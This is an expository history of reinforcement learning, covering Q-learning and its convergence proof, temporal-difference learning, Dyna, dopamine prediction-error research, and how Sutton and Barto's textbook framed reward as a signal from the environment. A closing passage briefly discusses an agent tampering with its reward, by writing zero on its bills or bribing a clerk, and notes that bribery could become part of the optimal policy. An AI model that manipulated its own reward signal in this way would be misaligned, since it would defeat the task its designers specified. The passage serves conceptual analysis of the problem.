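The workshop manager, by contrast, can keep each bill as evidence of the costs and use it in later calculations. If the price of a new machine changes, a manager who also knows how machines wear out can correct that one figure and work out a new policy. The search element has no record of where the track ends, so if somebody halves the length of the cart's track, it will keep pushing as before until new failures change its weights.

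The critic learns something about the criterion, because its weights show which boxes tend to lead to failure. But a box can have a bad prediction either because it is close to the limit or because the controller usually pushes the wrong way there. The weights alone don't distinguish between these reasons, so they aren't enough to work out the rule that Barto and colleagues wrote.

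## Watkins's Q-learning and the joining of two traditions

By the mid-1980s researchers had two ways to find good decisions over time, but few people worked on both. Dynamic programming could find the best policy for an MDP, but it needed all the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. The pole-balancing program learned without them, but Barto, Sutton and Anderson had not shown what mathematical problem its critic was solving. The two methods also seemed to run in opposite directions, because Bellman's calculation starts at the last stage and works back, while a learner can only go forwards. In 1989 Christopher Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, connected them with a method he called Q-learning.

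### Earlier links

A few people had come close before Watkins. In the early 1960s John Andreae developed a learning machine called STeLLA at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in England. Andreae and Gaines (1966), in *An Introductory Description of the STeLLA Learning Machine*, explain that a controller might learn because adapting to each environment in turn takes less storage than being prepared for all of them at once. STeLLA learned by trial and error and passed credit from later situations back to earlier ones. In 1969 Andreae described learning machines in terms of MDPs, possibly before anyone else, but his work was little known.

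Ian Witten, who built on Andreae's work, published a controller for MDPs in 1977 that learns the value of each state while it runs. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects its estimate of $v(s)$:

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s) \,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the *step size*, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the old estimate and the sum of the reward and the discounted next estimate. The critic in the pole-balancing program used nearly the same rule.

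Paul Werbos made a similar proposal in 1977, in a paper on forecasting methods for global crisis warning. Barto, Sutton and Watkins write in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that he was the first person they knew of to suggest such rules as a form of dynamic programming.

Sutton named the family *temporal-difference learning* in 1988 and studied it as a way of making predictions. Barto and his co-authors point out that $r$ does not have to be a reward for this purpose, because the rule can predict the discounted sum of any signal the learner can observe. They suggest speech recognition as an application, where the signal might identify a word once it has ended and the prediction would anticipate that identification.

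A learner can correct one estimate with a later one, without waiting for the actual return, because the later estimate comes with at least one observed reward and its own error is discounted. If no estimate is wrong by more than 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the expected value of $r + \gamma v(s')$ is wrong by at most 9. If the learner waits for three rewards before using an estimate, the limit falls to about 7.3. The actual return has no such bias, but it depends on all the chance events that follow, and Sutton showed that it is often the worse estimate.

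### An animal inside the model

Watkins recalls in *Reinforcement Learning: some history* how he came to the subject. He had tried and failed to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops, and had left Cambridge for a job at Philips Research Laboratories. In 1987 Philips sent him to a machine learning workshop in California, where he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. During the coffee break Sutton introduced himself and gave him some papers, including the one on pole balancing.

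Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home and felt sure that some theory must explain why the algorithm worked. He found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962) in the Philips library, which was small and a little out of date. Bellman and Dreyfus assumed in the book that the whole MDP was known. Watkins wondered what would happen if "a small animal or agent were living inside an MDP" without knowing its structure. It would see one state at a time, choose an action, receive a reward and move to the next state. He wanted to know whether it could still learn the best policy, and how much it would have to remember.

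This recollection dates from decades later, but his thesis starts from much the same question. *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (Watkins, 1989) begins with behavioural ecology, in which biologists use dynamic programming to calculate how an animal ought to behave. Like Bellman's analyst, the biologist assigns each outcome a value for the animal, perhaps as a chance of surviving the winter, and works out the best policy from that. Watkins thought it implausible that animals do such calculations themselves. He looked for methods that would let an animal learn the optimal values of its actions without modelling its environment or remembering situations and actions for long.

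### From the Bellman equation to an update

In the Bellman equation for the best policy, the maximum over actions is outside the average over next states. To apply the equation to a worn machine, the workshop's owner has to compare running the machine with replacing it, which requires knowing what each option costs and where it leads. A single observed transition gives information about only one of these options.

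Watkins worked with the value of an action instead of the value of a state. Let $q_*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then $v_*(s)$ is the largest $q_*(s,a)$ in that state, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$q_*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b q_*(s',b)$$

Now the average is on the outside. Each action has its own equation, and the right-hand side is the expected value of something that a learner can observe by taking that action once. Suppose the learner does so, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$. With its current estimates $Q$ in place of the true values, it can calculate

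$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$$

This number may be too high or too low on any one occasion, because the transition was partly chance. Its average over many occasions is exactly the right-hand side of the equation, with $Q$ for $q_*$. So the learner moves its estimate only part of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

This is Q-learning. The estimates for all other pairs of state and action stay as they were.

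Suppose the workshop manager starts with every estimate at 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. The machine is worn and the manager replaces it, which brings a reward of −3 and a good machine. The new estimate for replacing a worn machine is

$$0 + 0.5\,[\,-3 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0\,] = -1.5$$

The next table continues from there. When the machine is worn, the manager always takes the action with the higher estimate.

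| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | New estimate for this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worn | Replace | −3 | Good | −1.5 |
| 2 | Good | Run | 0 | Worn | 0 |
| 3 | Worn | Run | −2 | Worn | −1 |
| 4 | Worn | Run | −2 | Worn | −1.95 |
| 5 | Worn | Replace | −3 | Good | −2.25 |
| 6 | Good | Run | 0 | Worn | −0.88 |

At step 6 the estimate for running a good machine first reflects the cost of wear, although running a good machine has never cost anything. The true values are about −9.31 for running a good machine, −12.24 for running a worn one and −11.38 for replacing it, so the manager's estimates are still far off.

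The manager tried both actions here only because the estimates started too high. Each action looked worse once tried, which made the other look better. Watkins warns that in a large problem, high starting estimates make a learner explore far too much. Low ones also cause problems, which he illustrates with a learner on a grid of 500 by 500 squares that picks its action at random one time in ten. The values spread back from the target slowly and in irregular fingers, and the learner habitually follows certain paths that are not the best. He concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm, and the other half is the control of exploration.

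### Why the estimates converge

Watkins's thesis sketched a proof that the estimates approach the true values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to tell him that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and they repaired it together. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) assume that rewards are bounded, along with the two conditions already mentioned, that each pair of state and action has its own entry and that every pair is tried infinitely often. They admit that the last condition may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes depend on chance.

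The remaining condition concerns the step sizes. If $\alpha_i$ is the step size on the $i$-th occasion that the learner tries a given pair, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfies both requirements. The first stops the steps from shrinking too fast. If they halved each time, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, about 29 per cent of the learner's initial guess would always remain in the estimate. The second makes random variation average out, which does not happen with a constant step size of 0.5. Even if all the other estimates were correct, the number calculated for a good machine would be −8.38 whenever the machine stayed good and −10.24 whenever it wore out. The correct value is the average of the two, −9.31, but with a constant step size of 0.5, half of the estimate would always come from the latest transition.

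The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each transition the learner has experienced goes on a card, with the oldest near the bottom of the pile and the initial guesses on the bottom card. To take an action in a given state, the player removes cards from the top until one matches both, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the step size used for that transition. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. If it lands tails, the player discards the card and looks for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial guess, and the game ends.

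Watkins and Dayan prove that the learner's estimates are exactly the best expected returns in this game. In the workshop example, a player who replaces a worn machine after step 5 has a 1/2 chance of collecting −3 from the fifth card, a 1/4 chance of collecting −3 from the first, and a 1/4 chance of ending at the initial guess of 0. Each replacement leads to a good machine, whose value from the cards below is 0, so the expected return is −2.25, which matches the table.

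As the pile grows, the average rewards and the frequencies of next states in the game approach those of the real system. Two MDPs with almost the same rewards and probabilities have almost the same values, so the estimates approach the true values. Other researchers soon proved the same result under weaker conditions by treating Q-learning as a case of *stochastic approximation*, the statistical theory of solving equations from noisy measurements.

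### What happened to the reward function

The Bellman equation uses a reward function $r(s,a)$ that somebody has to supply, while the Q-learning update uses only $r$, the number received on one transition. Watkins and Dayan assume only that this number is random, with a mean that depends on the state and action, and the learner starts without knowing the mean. Howard's analysts drew up a table of costs in advance, but here the rewards arrive as data, one transition at a time. A problem with a noisy or unknown reward is also no harder to state than one with a known reward, because the update is the same.

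Since only the average reward matters in Q-learning, errors in recording the reward do no lasting harm if they average to zero. If they don't, the estimates converge just as reliably, but to the values of a problem with different rewards.

As with the critic's weights in pole balancing, nobody can work out the reward function from the finished estimates. Suppose the workshop had a cheaper supplier who charged 2.07 for a replacement but delivered a worn machine half the time. The value of replacing a worn machine would still be −11.38 and the other two values would not change, so nobody could tell from the three numbers alone which supplier the workshop used.

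The same thing can happen to an engineer's cost function. Steven Bradtke applied Q-learning to Kalman's regulator and noticed that the value of an input is a quadratic function of state and input, so that a standard least-squares method can estimate its coefficients. For the plant $x' = x + u$ with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step, the expected total cost of using input $u$ now and the best inputs later is

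$$2.62\,x^2 + 3.24\,xu + 2.62\,u^2$$

This is smallest at $u = -0.618x$, the control that Kalman's equations give. A learner can fit the three coefficients to observed states, inputs and costs without knowing the plant or the weights. The engineer still chooses the weights, but the learner gets only the resulting cost at each step.

### Payoffs, rewards and costs

Barto was on sabbatical at Watkins's Cambridge college in the spring of 1989. He and Sutton both commented on drafts of the thesis, and Barto became its external examiner. The three then wrote two papers together. *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1990) introduced dynamic programming to readers interested in animal learning. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* was for neural network researchers.

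That paper takes its formal statement of the problem from a textbook on dynamic programming and uses the word "payoff". It lists the payoff function among the things that dynamic programming requires in advance, then explains how to do without it. The learner uses the payoff it has just received instead of the expected payoff, and the state it has just reached instead of an average over next states. Barto and colleagues describe this as letting the real system serve as the model. The payoff function, which an analyst used to supply, is now part of that system, like the physics of the cart or the habits of the customers. They also match payoffs to what psychologists call primary reinforcers, such as food, and estimated values to secondary reinforcers, such as the click before food.

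Sutton and colleagues presented Q-learning to control engineers in 1991. Engineers call an adaptive method *indirect* if it estimates a model of the system being controlled and computes the control from that model. Recomputing the control takes little computation for a linear regulator, but for a general MDP it means solving a dynamic programming problem again whenever the model changes. Most earlier work on adaptive control of MDPs did this. Q-learning is *direct* because it estimates the values of actions without forming a model, so it needs far less computation per step.

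They also suggested replacing the table with a neural network trained to output $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ for the state and action just experienced. This makes large problems manageable, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

In 1996 Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis of MIT published a book on such combinations of dynamic programming and neural networks, which they called *neuro-dynamic programming*. They came from control theory and operations research, and they kept the language of costs. In a paper on the subject, Bertsekas writes Bellman's equation as

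$$J^*(i) = \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(i,u,j) + J^*(j) \mid i,u \,\big]$$

where $g(i,u,j)$ is the cost of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ under decision $u$, and $J^*$ is the lowest expected cost from then on. The decision-maker "incurs" this cost, as a firm can do long before it sees a bill. Much of this work trains the controller on a computer simulation, and an analyst who programs the simulation has to program the cost as well. The learner may still see only samples of the cost, but somebody has its formula.

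### Whether the joining needed a signal

The derivation replaces both the average over next states and the expected reward, but the first can be replaced without the second. A manager who has the owner's table but does not know how often machines wear out must observe the next state, because the transition probabilities are unknown, but can still take $r(s,a)$ from the table in every update. The convergence theorem covers this as a case in which the reward for a given state and action does not vary.

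Sampling can be useful even when the transition probabilities are known. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of backgammon, which has about $10^{20}$ states. The rules, the odds of the dice and a reward for winning are easy to write down, but solving the Bellman equation would take thousands of years on a fast computer. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned from games it played against itself, and became exceptionally strong. Tesauro already knew the reward function. Sampling helped because it let the program concentrate its computation on positions that actually come up in play.

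The case for treating reward as a signal is much stronger for the question Watkins began with, since an animal has no table of what each food is worth. Even then, the learner can reconstruct a reward function from the signal. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a design called *Dyna*, which records the reward and next state that follow each action and builds a model from them. Between real steps, in what Sutton calls planning, it picks a state and an action, gets a reward and a next state from the model, and applies the same update as it would to a real transition.

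Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Without planning, the learner learned very little from its first few trips, since each added only about one more step to the path it knew. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. This version of Dyna was based on the pole-balancing design, but Sutton also built versions based on Q-learning. The update worked equally well with imagined rewards, which came from a function stored inside the learner.

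In one version Sutton also changed the reward that the learner used. If the learner had not tried an action for $n$ steps, the update added a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ to the reward, which raised the estimated value of neglected actions. The bonus existed only in the learner's calculation, and Sutton still judged the learner by the rewards from the maze alone. For the first 3,000 steps, while only a long path was open, the learner with the bonus collected rewards slightly more slowly than it could have, because it kept trying other routes. When Sutton then opened a shortcut, only this learner, of the three he compared, found it.

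## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Q-learning showed that a machine could learn to act well without knowing in advance what anything is worth, but it did not show that any animal learns this way. In the 1990s, recordings from monkeys' brains suggested that some nerve cells compute a quantity very similar to the prediction error in Watkins's and Sutton's rules.

These cells release *dopamine*, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. They lie in the midbrain and send fibres to regions involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. Biologists had already connected them with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effect of dopamine, and rats will press a bar to stimulate the dopamine pathways through an electrode, often choosing this over food or sex.

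### What the neurons did

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed experiments in which Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate at exactly the time the juice was due. No signal marked that moment, more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the delay.

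Each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons. Juice and a morsel of apple caused the same bursts, but puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water did not cause them. New stimuli that caught the monkey's attention also caused bursts, usually for only a few presentations. A theory based on reward alone does not explain these bursts to new stimuli unless it adds a bonus for novelty, similar to the one Sutton gave neglected actions in Dyna.

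Peter Dayan, who had helped Watkins prove that Q-learning converges, recognised the pattern while working at the Salk Institute in California, according to the British Neuroscience Association. Journals rejected an earlier paper on the primate data seven times before it appeared in 1996, Read Montague recalls in an article by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

### The three findings as arithmetic

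Schultz and colleagues write the prediction error as

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma\,V(t+1) - V(t)$$

where $V(t)$ is the animal's prediction at time $t$. Suppose that the juice is worth 1 and that there is no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the prediction just before it is 0.

| Situation | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
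| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

A positive error corresponds to a burst and a negative one to a dip below the normal rate of firing.

The formula also describes how the burst moves. In a simple example, the delay has two steps, one starting at the light and one starting halfway to the juice, and each step has its own prediction. Both predictions start at 0. After each step, the animal corrects the prediction it made at the start of that step by half of the error.

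| Trial | Error at the light | Error halfway | Error at the juice | Error if the juice were withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.88 |

The three errors in a rewarded trial always add up to 1, so learning moves the error to an earlier time without changing its total. The table also shows that, during training, a missing reward should cause a clear dip before the light causes much of a burst. The simulation by Schultz and colleagues has many more steps, and its model also learns the timing of the reward well before its response reaches the earliest cue.

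Behavioural experiments provided independent evidence that errors drive learning. If a light has regularly come before food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, a rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. The light already predicts the food, so the error is zero when the food arrives.

One of the recordings fits the simple version less well. When the juice came half a second late, the neurons dipped at the usual time and fired when it arrived, as the formula requires. When it came half a second early, they fired but did not dip at the usual time. In the simple version they should have dipped, because the prediction based on the light would still be 1 and no juice would follow. One way to fix this is to assume that early juice cancels the rest of the prediction, but this adds an assumption about how the brain represents the situation.

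### What dopamine carries

Until then, the reward signal had been an input line in a diagram or a number in a simulation. Dopamine gave researchers something physical to measure. It reaches many parts of the brain at once and seems to carry a single quantity, and neuroscientists could use the theory to predict how that quantity should change within a fraction of a second. Dynamic programming also influenced the neuroscience. The 1997 paper uses it to explain how actions are chosen, and cites Bellman and Howard.

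Barto considers it important that he and others developed the algorithms without knowing anything about how dopamine neurons behave. He also suggests that the brain might use the error both to learn to predict and to choose actions, as the pole-balancing program did. As evidence that dopamine can strengthen behaviour, he cites a 2018 experiment by Athalye and colleagues. They triggered dopamine neurons in mice whenever another group of neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the pattern became more frequent.

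But the recordings identified neurons that carry the prediction error $\delta$, not the reward $r(t)$. After training, these neurons no longer respond to the juice, even though the monkey still gets it and the juice is still worth 1 in the model. In pole balancing, $\delta$ corresponds to the signal that the learner computed, and $r(t)$ corresponds to the −1 that Barto and his colleagues wrote into the program.

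Schultz and colleagues say that a brain computing this error would need "access to a measure of reward value". Their diagram shows this measure as an arrow into the midbrain, but they do not say which cells compute it or by what rule. In the experiment, a person controlled the valve and decided when the monkey got a drop of juice, but the drop's value depended on the monkey. Schultz and colleagues point out that design goals determine the equivalent of reward in engineered systems, whereas an animal values the same stimulus differently depending on its internal state and experience. They also warn that an animal guided only by a single number might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

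### Rewards shaped by evolution

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave evolution the role that a designer has in engineering. They separated the reward function, from which an agent learns, from a *fitness function* $F$, which scores the agent's whole life, for instance by how often it ate. The best reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

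$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(h)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from $r$, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The computer tried many candidate reward functions. For each one, simulated agents started with no knowledge, learned from its rewards throughout their lives, and received a fitness score at the end.

In one experiment, agents lived on a small grid with two boxes that could hold food, and their fitness depended only on eating. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of life. An agent rewarded only for eating had no reason to learn about the boxes before then. The best reward function also rewarded opening them, so its agents played with empty boxes when young and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. In another experiment, agents could eat only when they were not thirsty. Fitness again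 depended only on eating, but the best reward function gave some reward for not being thirsty.

An agent that could work out the best policy at birth would need no reward other than fitness itself. These agents had to learn in a limited time, and rewards for useful intermediate steps sped up their learning. The results show that selection could produce a reward function quite different from fitness, but not that it did so in any particular animal. The researchers also chose the fitness functions and the range of candidate reward functions.

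On this account, nobody sets an animal's reward function, but it can still be wrong when judged by fitness. If boxes in a new environment never contained food, the agents would still get a reward for opening them.

### Rewards from bodily need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived reward from the state of the body. The body has a preferred level for quantities such as water, glucose and temperature. Let the *drive* $D$ measure how far the body is from those levels. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

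$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is short of three units of water and the drive is the square of the shortage. The first unit it drinks reduces the drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The second brings a reward of 3 and the third a reward of 1. A fourth would take the animal past its preferred level and bring a reward of −1. The reward from the same amount of water thus depends on how much the animal needs it, and for a thirsty animal water can be worth more than food.

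Adding up the discounted rewards over an unlimited time gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The animal cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, so maximizing reward is the same as keeping later drives as small as possible. This holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out, as the critic's predictions did in pole balancing, and only the first and last remain. An animal that stayed thirsty all day and drank in the evening would then earn as much reward as one that drank at once.

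Klopf had set maximising against *homeostasis*, the tendency of living things to keep their condition steady. Barto told Communications of the ACM that Minsky made the same complaint, that homeostatic systems are really good at doing nothing. The equation shows that the two ideas are compatible, since an animal that maximises this particular reward also keeps its body steady. The theory applies most naturally to needs that have a preferred level. It doesn't obviously explain opening an empty box, which the simulated agents did because their reward function rewarded it directly.

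The brain has to learn from a drink before the water reaches the blood, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it estimates the benefit from taste and similar cues. That estimate can be wrong, as when a sweetener without calories produces a reward for a need it does not meet. The rule "reward whatever reduces the drive" is still correct in this case, but it is applied to a wrong estimate.

### Errors about things other than reward

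In 2019 Barto considered it almost universally accepted that bursts of dopamine activity convey reward prediction errors. Several experiments have since challenged the idea that these errors concern only reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats that were learning to predict neutral cues, before any reward was involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions as well as later errors in predicting reward. A burst of dopamine therefore need not concern reward. This is consistent with Sutton's rule, which can predict any signal the learner observes.

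*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports a more direct test, in which researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons while rats learned what followed a cue. If the activation acted as a positive error in a method like Q-learning, the cue should have gained value. It did not. The rats instead learned to link the cue with whatever came next, even when that was worth nothing to them. That link is closer to the stored model in Dyna than to a table of values.

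The theory also has less support when the outcome is unpleasant. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* (2022) describes rats that heard a tone followed by white noise at 80 or 96 decibels. When the noise was unexpectedly loud or soft for that tone, dopamine release did not differ significantly.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction error altogether. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back and checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine then indicates whether an event is one whose causes are worth learning. The animal can still make predictions, which it gets from Bayes' rule:

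$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = p(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

If a tone comes before every drop of sugar water but only one tone in ten leads to a drop, the backward association is 100 per cent and the forward prediction is 10 per cent. The theory assumes that some stimuli are innately meaningful, so it takes primary reward as given, as the prediction-error theory does.

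Both theories account for most of the classic results, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in mice for which the theories predict different outcomes. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The reward prediction error should be largest for the first drops, when the mice expect nothing, and then decrease slightly, but the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to need time to discover that they liked the sugar water.

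Different versions of the prediction-error theory predict different results in some of the tests. When Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar water from 3 to 9 seconds, the response to the tone did not change significantly. The tone's value should have fallen from 0.73 to 0.39 if the discount factor were 0.9 per second, but stayed at 1 if there were no discounting, as in the arithmetic above. The result therefore counts against strong discounting more than against prediction errors in general.

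The most direct reply came from Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairs of cue and reward. The dopamine response to the cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue preceded them. The backward theory should predict a fall in both cases, because in both a smaller share of rewards follows the original cue. Qian and colleagues could explain the results with prediction errors, provided the model also learns values for the time between trials.

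### The tests of 2026

The laboratory that proposed the backward theory has since published two more sets of experiments. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, varied the time between rewards. Mice that received a tone and sugar water about once a minute needed 94 pairings before they began to lick at the tone, while mice that received them once every ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after roughly an hour and a half of training, and the extra pairings did not make the first group learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

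The backward theory predicts this, because it holds that the animal updates the association only when a reward arrives and weights each update in proportion to the time since the last reward. It also predicts that mice should need fewer rewards if some tones go unrewarded. When half of the tones led to nothing, the mice needed 45 rewards, about half as many as before. With an hour between rewards, however, the rule predicted that the mice would learn after 1.3 pairings, and they took 3.6.

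The formula for the prediction error doesn't determine the step size, so one could make it proportional to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tried this and got an approximate fit, but object that nothing in the theory justifies the choice. Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the theory. In mice that got a reward half the time, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip for a missing reward only after about 107. In the four-trial table above, the dip comes first. Burke and colleagues accept that a version of the theory in which animals learn the timing only after the association might explain the order seen in the mice.

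In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in mice. If a tone stops leading to sugar water, mice stop licking when they hear it, but they start again within a few trials once the sugar water returns, so the memory must have survived. They trained mice on two tones, A and B, and then stopped rewarding A. Mice that heard only A during this period later relearned it quickly. Mice that also heard B, still followed by sugar water half the time, relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards that followed B, the memory of A survived.

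Jeong and colleagues tested whether mice in the first group had treated the period without rewards as a new situation and kept their old predictions for the old one, as a defender of prediction errors could argue. Some mice first heard A alone, without reward, for five days, which should have been enough to store the old prediction. They then had sessions with B and its rewards, in which A never sounded. These mice also relearned A slowly. This cannot happen in the simple prediction-error model, because an error changes only the predictions attached to cues that are present. A recurrent neural network trained on prediction errors, the kind of model that Qian and colleagues had used, also failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. Other laboratories have yet to repeat the experiment.

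## How a textbook and a software interface fixed the convention

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* in 1998 and a second edition in 2018. The book became the field's standard textbook. Sutton and Barto describe reward as something the learner receives, and between the two editions programmers built the same description into the software that researchers use to test their algorithms.

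### The textbook definition

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter that sets out the model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent observes a state $S_0$ and takes an action $A_0$. The environment then returns a reward $R_1$ and a new state $S_1$, and the exchange continues:

$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \dots$$

Sutton and Barto formalise the agent's goal in terms of "a special signal, called the reward", which passes from the environment to the agent at every step.

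The textbook uses "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers use "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because, according to a footnote, the new terms mean something to more readers. The equations stay the same, but the engineer, who chose the cost function in Kalman's problem, does not appear in the textbook's diagram, which has only two boxes, the agent and the environment. If the agent may not choose its own reward, the reward has to come from the environment, together with the physics.

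The second edition also builds this into the notation. One function describes everything the environment does:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1} = s',\, R_{t+1} = r \mid S_t = s,\, A_t = a\}$$

The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook uses $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and brings the reward $r$. The first edition had separate symbols for the transition probabilities and the expected rewards. In the preface to the second edition, Sutton and Barto call expected rewards "sufficient for dynamic programming but not for reinforcement learning".

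In the workshop, suppose the bill for running a worn machine is 1 or 3 with equal chance. The owner still needs only the average bill. But the manager, who learns from the bills, may get a reward of −1 one week and −3 the next, so describing the manager's experience requires the probability of each reward, such as $p(\text{worn}, -1 \mid \text{worn}, \text{run}) = 0.5$.

Howard and Puterman listed the rewards separately from the transition probabilities. Sutton and Barto combine them in one function, which they call the *dynamics* of the MDP. If the owner decides that replacing a machine should count as 6 instead of 3, the dynamics change, just as they would if the machines began to wear out faster. The notation does not show that a person chose the reward and could change it.

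Another objection concerns the choice of states, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves to whoever sets up the problem. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions the usual assumption that a description of the world and a reward function are separate, and proposes that both may emerge together from an agent's goal. The workshop described earlier is a small example, since its owner's goal of staying within a budget made past spending part of the state.

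### Where the boundary lies

Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the physical body of the robot or animal. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do an animal's muscles. One robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. A high-level agent's decisions then form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

Wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn, they put the computation of reward outside the agent, "because it defines the task facing the agent". They conclude that the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. If the workshop manager could fill in the bills, writing 0 on all of them would give the best possible return whatever happened to the machine. Every way of running the workshop would then be equally good, and the manager would have no task left. The rule excludes only arbitrary changes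 because a good manager does change the bills, by replacing the machine in time.

This is a good argument against letting the agent set its own reward, but it doesn't show that the agent has to receive one. Kalman's controller could not change the weights in its cost function either, and it never received a number calculated from them. The owner could satisfy Sutton and Barto's condition just as well by giving the manager a copy of the table instead of sending bills, as long as the manager could not change the costs in force.

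The argument also can't establish that a real agent is unable to change its reward. In the chapter, the reward computation "must be" beyond the agent's arbitrary control, which is a requirement for whoever builds the system. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides state this limit as a fact, placing the computation in the environment "because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily". If the workshop's clerk takes bribes, drawing a line between the manager and the clerk will not prevent bribery. Bribery becomes another action in the MDP, and the optimal policy includes it if a bribe lowers the bills by more than it costs.

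### A signal that somebody designs

Shortly after defining reward as a signal from the environment, Sutton and Barto describe it as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". "You" are the designer, who is not in either box of the diagram. So the same pages treat reward as both a signal and a specification. The agent receives a number from its environment, and the designer has arranged for that number to reflect what they want the agent to achieve.

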